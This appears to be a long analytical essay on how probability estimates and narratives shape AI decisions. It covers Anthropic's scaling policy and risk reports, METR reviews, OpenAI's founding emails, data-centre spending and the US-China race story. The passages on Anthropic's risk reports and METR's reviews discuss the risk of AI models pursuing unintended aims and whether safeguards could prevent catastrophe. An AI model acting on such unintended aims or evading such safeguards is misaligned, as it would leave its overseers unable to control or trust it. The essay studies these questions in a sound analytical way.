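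*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees were surveyed in August. Running each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model gave a median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do today, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But they differed over how far AI would get by 2030. This may be because employees share a story in which progress keeps accelerating. It could equally be because they have seen different evidence, since 59% of the staff, against 26% of the adults who use AI at work, said that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI. Self-selection may also contribute, because people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at Anthropic.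 The survey can't separate these explanations.

Long debate doesn't seem to remove such differences. Before the Forecasting Research Institute set up its panel, it had AI sceptics and worried experts debate the risk at length, and the two sides stayed far apart. Under the theory of degrees of belief, someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 30% can both be consistent, and neither is then open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A minister who consults both still has to decide whom to believe, and she could do so on the strength of a good story or a forecaster's track record.

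### What company rules measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. It lists abilities that would call for stronger protection and a standard of argument for each. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard concerns probability, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly more likely".

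The policy does use numbers where Anthropic thinks it can measure something. Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It would also reach the threshold if AI progress doubled in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year makes AI development nine times more effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

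Even these measurable quantities have been hard to specify. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between its models and a dangerous ability, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. In July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated research and admitted that the idea had been hard to define.

Anthropic grades overall risk in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In a risk summary that spring, Anthropic had called a model's overall risk very low but higher than before. The headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follow the steps of a probability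 calculation but use words instead of numbers. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and says that if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

A risk rating given in words is hard to check against events, so it matters a lot whether outsiders find the reasoning behind it sound. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and did not think it adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because the safeguards were good. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently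 ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

These ratings feed into decisions. The policy requires Anthropic to explain whether benefits justify the risks it has identified, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say. But no rating obliges them to stop, so the misalignment rating crossed no threshold when it rose from "very low" to "low".

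### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this, since the doubling counts if Anthropic observes it or expects it.

This is the clearest case here of a company using a forecast in its formal decisions. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any risk report on it that has significant redactions. Outsiders can't tell what odds Anthropic had in mind, because the policy doesn't define how likely something has to be before the company "expects" it, so the word could cover a 55% chance of a doubling or a 95% chance.

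Outside evidence was consistent with this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

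METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. They still had to choose an interpretation, even with a numerical threshold. Conviction Narrative Theory would predict that people choose the one that feels right. But a careful forecaster might also declare the threshold met early, because waiting until the doubling is beyond dispute would defeat the purpose of a warning.

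### Loaded dice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thought this was wrong because it treats the odds as fixed.

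He is right that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but probability theory can handle a chance that depends on what people do. The standard tool is conditional probability, which here means the chance of disaster if people act in a certain way. Suppose developers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and the chance of disaster is 5% if they are careful and 45% if they are careless. The overall chance is then 25%.

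(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 45%) = 25%

That matches the figure Amodei gave Axios, but so would 24% with care and 26% without it. How people behave greatly changes the risk in the first case but barely changes it in the second. His essay is best read as claiming that the world is like the first case, which is a claim about probabilities even though he gives no numbers.

Amodei's critics dispute his conditional estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little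 argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. If each of them stated the chance of disaster under a purely domestic slowdown, readers could at least see how far apart they are.

AI leaders have a reason not to state publicly how likely they think disaster is. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and "self-fulfilling". Unlike a prediction about dice, a leader's forecast can change the outcome. If the head of an AI company announces a 90% chance of disaster, his safety researchers may give up, or his government may step in. A public number is partly an attempt to influence people, so it may differ from the number he uses in private.

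### Build, or leave it to a rival?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a powerful new model. It estimates the chance of catastrophe as *p* if it builds and *q* if it abstains, in which case a rival may build instead. If a catastrophe would be equally bad either way and nothing else is at stake, building is safer only if *p* is below *q*. With *p* at 20%, the company should build if *q* is 25% and abstain if *q* is 15%.

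*q* is the chance that the rival builds its model multiplied by the chance that the model then causes a catastrophe. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival goes ahead. If it also thinks the rival's model would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, *q* is 25%. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% instead, *q* is 15%. The decision then depends on how dangerous the rival's unbuilt model would be, which the company probably knows less about than anything else in the calculation.

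An executive can't decide whether her company should build advanced AI from a single p(doom). Suppose she puts the chance of doom at 20% and thinks her company is as likely to build as not. Her 20% could be the average of a 15% chance if the company builds and a 25% chance if it doesn't, in which case it should build. The two figures could also be reversed, in which case it should abstain.

Her beliefs about the rival will settle it. *q* is high if she sees the rival as reckless and certain to press on, and low if she thinks its leaders are as frightened as she is and would gladly slow down if somebody else went first. She also has to consider how her own decision affects the rival. If her building makes the rival hurry and cut corners, *p* should include the extra danger. A story in which the rival races at full speed whatever she does will leave that danger out.

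Anthropic's policy contains this kind of reasoning, but without the numbers. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In other words, *q* might exceed *p*. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

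Anthropic's commitments depend on how it sees its rivals. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise doesn't apply if the evidence about competitors is unclear, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. A company will usually have unclear evidence, so how the rule treats doubt may matter more than any estimate of *p*.

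If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, it must publish what it knows about their abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic bases its decisions on a story, because people can rank two dangers without measuring either. But without numbers, it is hard to say how close the decision was or how much good news about a rival should be enough to reverse it.

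### Where probabilities do guide choices

Rough odds are good enough when a wide range of them would lead to the same decision. Suppose a foundation is considering a $10 million grant for safety research. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, and the grant would lower its probability by one in a million, the expected benefit is $100 million. That is ten times the cost, so the grant is worth making even if the foundation has overestimated its effect fivefold. Economists who have modelled the problem find that even a small risk of extinction would justify substantial spending on safety. A foundation also makes many grants, so it can compare them on the same rough scale.

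Insurers have to estimate probabilities, because they set a premium by adding a margin to the expected loss. For everyday failures, such as a chatbot that promises customers refunds they aren't owed, they will be able to count claims as they accumulate, as Knight's fire insurer counted burnt houses. They have no such record for the loss of control over an AI system, which might also destroy the insurer before it could pay the claim.

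Tests of AI models also produce real frequencies. METR measures how long a task a model can complete with 80% success by giving models tasks and counting how often they succeed. Decision-makers can tie plans to results like these. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Two officials who disagree about the odds of AGI by 2030 could still agree on these triggers.

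Governments have mostly used forecasts less than this. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their predicted dates for AGI would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

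Forecasters could use the same method on *p* and *q*. They could estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 if a leading company stops for a year, and the chance if it carries on. The company needs the difference between the two estimates. But only one of these futures will happen, so the forecasters would never find out whether they had the difference right.

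## Which stories have guided the AI companies?

The choice between building powerful AI and leaving it to a rival predates OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. They launched OpenAI that December.

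Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made much of the founders' correspondence public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. Both sides were trying to win a dispute, and some passages are redacted, but the emails are still better evidence than speeches because the founders were writing to one another before they knew how things would turn out.

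### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI's founders thought Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, was far ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. Altman almost didn't start OpenAI because catching up looked hopeless, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though maybe not 50%. Three days later, while approving higher pay for recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Greg Brockman, another founder, to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

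That message contains a dreaded future, a strong feeling about it and a decision, much as CNT would predict. But Musk had also put rough odds on that future. Someone who gave a rival even a 10% chance of dominating the world could justify a few generous salaries with an expected-value calculation. We can't tell from the emails which kind of reasoning moved him.

Altman's original argument also went from "nobody can stop this" to "someone else should get there first" without asking whether a second strong developer would make the first one hurry. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, answered that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment.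 Musk agreed five minutes later. Tuckett's fund managers disposed of their worries similarly, raising each one and then finding an answer to it.

Sutskever and Brockman raised a larger doubt in 2017, while the founders were negotiating a for-profit company that Musk would initially control. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. They admitted they had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing him, and that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

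This is the clearest case of suppressed doubt in the emails, and the people who suppressed it described it. Sutskever and Brockman eventually acted on their doubt and applied the fear of one-man control to their main funder, at some risk to the project.

OpenAI started with little money by later standards. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. He left the board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm three months later and went on to raise billions, so its success since then doesn't prove him wrong.

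In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

OpenAI was founded to stop one developer from dominating, and Altman still told that story in private in 2023. In a text message that Internal Tech Emails (2026) published, he assured Musk that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else from gaining "unilateral control over AGI". But a few months earlier, the company was already trying to hold back new developers. In an email quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told his board that releasing a small free model would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money.

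### Anthropic and the inevitable

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Much like Altman, they argue that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so people who worry about it should be among the builders. Anthropic's leaders add the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that develops AI more safely gains an advantage and its rivals have to copy its methods. Anyone who accepts these arguments can treat fear of AI as a reason to build it, because the more dangerous AI seems, the worse it would be to leave it to careless people.

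The evidence for what Anthropic's founders believe is weaker than OpenAI's emails because it comes mostly from what they have published. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined a civilisation that had come safely through the arrival of powerful AI, with enormous advances in biology, economic development and peace. He later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for". This newer essay is about the danger on the way there. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Amodei thinks humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and may not be mature enough to use it.

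Amodei is open about wanting hope to keep people working on a frightening problem, which is close to the role that CNT gives emotion in long decisions. The claim that people imagine one future at a time fits him less well, since he wrote a whole essay about each of two futures. He also writes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, that the risks may not materialise, and that there may be other risks he hasn't considered. These caveats seem to fit Tuckett's view that people can hold a conviction while accepting that it may be wrong.

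Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable", and if that is true, no company can prevent it by staying out. I think the claim of inevitability is the weakest step in his argument. One company's absence might change little, but that doesn't mean AI would arrive on the same schedule if every worried founder stayed out. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI. Each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about. Believing that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, just as Amodei says believing in inevitable doom is. He does not think the pace is fixed, though, since he has called for the industry to slow down.

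The extra competition is the main drawback of Anthropic's bet. Whether it was worth accepting depends on how much of Anthropic's safety work rivals have copied, and whether they would have done that work anyway. Anthropic's policy now accounts for the possibility that rivals won't follow its lead.

Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* partly as a "positioning statement" by a man warning about a gold rush he was helping to lead. We can't tell from the essay alone whether he is sincere, because a clever salesman could have written the same thing.

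### More computing power

These founders wanted to build AGI because they feared a rival, and they needed so much money because of what they believed about how to build it.

Scaling laws are measurements. Researchers train models of different sizes, record how much computing power each one used, and measure its error, meaning how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The error falls along a smooth curve:

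error = a × C^(−b)

C is the computing power, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much computing power, or roughly a million times. The improvement is predictable, but each further step takes far more computing power than the last.

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document these scaling laws. He now describes them more broadly, saying that AI gets predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. Lockwood objects that this reinterprets scaling laws much as people reinterpreted Moore's Law, the old rule about the steady improvement of computer chips, so that it would still hold. He thinks progress looks smooth only from a distance. The objection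 has some force, because a law becomes harder to disprove when it is expanded to cover each new source of progress.

The story built on these measurements is that AGI will arrive at some point along the curve, and that whoever has the most computing power will reach it first. But the curve plots prediction errors, which can't show where that point is or whether it exists.

OpenAI's founders came to believe much of this story before researchers at the company published their scaling laws in 2020. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and that large computing clusters played "a less important role". By June 2017 he was attributing 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A month later he argued that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI if the computers were too slow, just as physicists could not work out how the universe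 works with too small a particle accelerator. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient".

Sutskever's July 2017 email is close to a textbook example of what Johnson and colleagues call a narrative. It has a cause (slow computers had held AI back), a sequence (faster chips, then the right algorithms, then AGI), an analogy with physics, and a prize (the chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born"). He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, researchers would have a real chance of waking up to AGI.

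But he was not suppressing doubt, since he listed several ideas that were still missing. He had also changed his mind within 17 months, while OpenAI's game-playing programs were improving as the company gave them more computers. A Bayesian who saw those improvements would have revised her beliefs in the same direction.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem within three years, but it took about nine for AI to help settle the Navier–Stokes problem. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020, which was far too optimistic. In 2017 he saw competition between AI agents in games as a key path to AGI, whereas OpenAI became known for its language models. But he was right that developers with far more computing power would get much better results, and this was the forecast that mattered most for the company's strategy.

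By 2017 his view of the cost had changed. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He thought people could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it could not raise enough as a non-profit to pay for the computing power it believed it needed, so it created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake.

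### The danger of spending too little

The four biggest spenders on data centres now invest more in two weeks than Sutskever expected AGI to cost in total, though much of that capacity serves paying customers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) tracked how the four companies' spending plans for 2026 changed during the year.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
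| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

The October total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Over the year to September, the cash the four had left after investment fell by 70%, to about $62 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Much of the money is already committed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. The four companies and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion for the coming years, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

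Executives give several reasons for their spending on AI. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, says demand still exceeds supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and believes the company's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, though he admits it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. In 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, accepted that the company might be spending too much but said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater", NBC DFW reported.

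Pichai's reason is an expected-utility argument without numbers. Suppose having too little capacity would cost Alphabet ten times as much as having too much. If *p* is the chance that demand turns out high, building is the better choice when 10 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A company with serious doubts about the AI boom could therefore still decide to build.

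The argument depends on the figure of ten, though, which nobody has measured. Executives will choose a higher figure if they imagine a rival taking their customers for good than if they imagine renting extra capacity a year later. The ratio should also change as spending rises, because each further data centre adds to the possible waste and is less likely to be needed. Pichai's argument was therefore stronger when the companies were spending a third as much. About 65% of Alphabet's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If demand came a decade late, most of the chips would no longer be useful, though the buildings might be.

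These executives are weighing two futures, which counts against CNT's claim that people imagine one at a time, unless they examined both and then settled on one. They also voice their doubts. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that companies might look back and find they had spent billions more than necessary. In October 2026 he said that Meta had committed up to $200 billion before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). The case does show people continuing to act despite doubt, which is part of what defines a conviction narrative. We can't tell from remarks prepared for investors whether emotion keeps them going.

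Some of the reasons for investing can also be measured. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's grew by 48%. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results, so investors were not backing the spending uncritically. Fitzgerald counted the mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's and Google's results and found none. A company can justify a data centre by pointing to the customers waiting for it, without believing any story about AGI.

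### Deep hype, and whether it came true

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a harsher account, in which the promise of AGI is designed to have no deadline. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which builds around a product and soon fades, from "deep hype", in which promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check the promise in the meantime, so money and attention keep coming.

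He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that help keep the promise of AGI open-ended. For example, people disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly once defined it as a system that generated at least $100 billion in profits. Leaders fill such gaps with what he calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people accept as near-facts because they come from scientists and engineers. In his account, predictions of disaster work as well as promises of abundance because both make AGI seem urgent and its developers important. He argues that venture capitalists reward such claims because they look for enormous returns from things that don't exist yet.

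He argues persuasively that vagueness can be convenient. But his evidence, a selection of public statements by AGI's promoters, can't show that investors would have held back without them. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which events since August 2025 have made much harder to maintain. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI developers. AI has also helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Investors who believed in rapid progress have seen a good deal of it, though none of this proves that AGI is near.

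Some of these promises are easier to check than others. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which is now close. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year. But he had described what he meant by powerful AI, including that it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone for weeks. Hassabis's hope that AGI will help people to colonise the galaxy can't be checked in this way, so the term "deep hype" fits it well but fits Legg's and Amodei's forecasts poorly.

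Belsunces Gonçalves compares the shared belief in AGI to faith. People in the field use similar language about each other. Amodei, for example, complains that some people think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. Like religious believers, those who believe in AGI speak of salvation and catastrophe, wait for an event whose expected date keeps changing, and feel that they are on the side of good. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that their rivals had far more resources but "we have right on our side".

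To judge whether a belief is religious, it is more useful to ask whether believers make specific predictions and change their minds when these fail than to look at their tone. People also use exalted language about things that turn out to be real. OpenAI's founders partly pass this test. Sutskever reversed his view of computing power, and Musk went from liking OpenAI's odds to giving it no chance. They were less willing to say in advance what would make them give up on AGI itself. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building AGI first, which typically meant a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter set no condition for changing course if AGI proved to be a long way off.

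## How did the story of a race with China come to shape American policy?

Officials in Washington came to fear China much as OpenAI's founders had feared Google. Many of them concluded that whoever builds powerful AI first will have enormous power over everyone else, so the United States should build it first. This race narrative has accompanied two nearly opposite policies, both intended to win the race. Joe Biden's administration kept the best American chips from China, while Donald Trump's moved towards selling China some chips.

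The most detailed history is a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, *When the chips are down*. It traces how the technology industry used the story to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the story in advertisements, company papers and congressional testimony, and compares what people said with their contracts, donations and careers. This method can show who told the story and what they stood to gain, but not what officials would have done if nobody had told it.

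Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Transformer's main funder, also funded two of the research organisations that Liu says influenced Biden's policy, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Liu works at a journalism centre it supports, and Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses the funding and includes the funder's grantees in its account, though it criticises the companies that fought regulation most strongly.

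### From a Go match to the chip controls

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. An unsigned post on the blog Plain Sight estimates that 280 million people in China watched, and credits the match with prompting China's national AI programme. The timing is consistent with that claim, but an unsigned post is weak evidence of the Chinese government's motives.

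In 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, describes work under the plan at some 30 organisations on conventional AI, on AI inspired by the brain's wiring, and on links between brains and computers. According to CSET, China saw this research as moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). American fears therefore had some basis from the start, although leading the world in AI is a much broader aim than reaching AGI first.

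The American reaction was quick. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

Two years later the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was underprepared. The commission wanted more federal money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

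At this stage the story was mostly about weapons and industry, and a person could believe in it without having any opinion about AGI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes such language largely to "securitisation", the treatment of AI as a security matter because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Liu cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on these restrictions to a few people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Schmidt's commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

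Liu says concern about AGI was part of the motive for restricting chips. Her evidence for the 2022 rules is mainly biographical. She also says AGI ideas spread among senior officials after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after the rules came out. Ordinary military competition could explain those rules, even if some of the people who wrote them were also thinking about AGI.

### The Biden White House and AGI

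After ChatGPT's release, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly (a "fast takeoff"), and that it could give its holder a lead large enough to dominate all rivals (a "decisive strategic advantage"). Officials who combined these ideas with the existing rivalry with China concluded that the United States had to stop China from reaching AGI first. Restricting China's access to chips was the obvious way to do this, because China depended on foreign suppliers for the best ones.

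In January 2025, as the Biden administration was leaving office, two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff had come back to the subject of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their remark that officials were "unusually blunt in private". Blunt private remarks are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, but these officials still had an audience because they were talking to journalists about their own record.

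Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the desire to lead in AGI was reportedly one motive for the chip controls and for the later, broader "diffusion rule", which limited access to American AI technology in countries around the world.

People outside the White House went further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose such a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), count Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among those who said democracies must build AGI before authoritarian states do.

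Amodei's version in *Machines of Loving Grace* was an "entente strategy" that he credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democracies, and confront them with a superior military if they refused. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computers and power stations.

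### Trump moves the finish line

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the order as a set of basic safety reporting requirements. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to alarm American developers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 is very unlikely to have prompted a decision made on the day of its release, but it gave the administration a strong argument for that decision.

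The AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging states from making their own AI rules, and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

Several of the people behind this policy did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved. For Sacks, winning meant the world running on the American "technology stack", which includes chips, data storage and AI models. An American company that sells chips abroad helps its country win a race for market share, but in a race to AGI the same sale helps a rival catch up.

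The two sides disagreed over chip sales by Nvidia and AMD, the American companies whose chips China most wanted. By September 2025 the administration had advanced plans to let them sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Amodei said the sales amounted to "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial reason for the change: American technology companies had made about as much as they could under the controls and were looking for customers abroad.

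The two administrations agreed on only a few elements of the story: that the United States was competing with China, that one side would win, and that losing would be terrible. They disagreed about what the two countries were racing towards and how soon the race would end.

In 2026 Trump still presented AI as a simple race with China. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed warnings about the technology on unnamed "negative forces". Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on the technology because America was ahead "by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By November, however,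 he was speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

### Four claims inside one story

In its full form, the race narrative combines four claims, and each policy depends on some of them more than others.

| Claim | Who held it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Altman, Amodei, Aschenbrenner and, after ChatGPT, senior Biden officials. Krishnan rejected it. | An urgent Manhattan Project for AGI |
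| It will arrive suddenly | Much of the policy world around Biden, and American laboratories that expect AI to automate AI research | Treating a lead of a few months as decisive |
| The first to reach it will dominate | Aschenbrenner, Amodei in his entente strategy, and Trump in a looser form | Denying rivals the means to build it, even at high cost |
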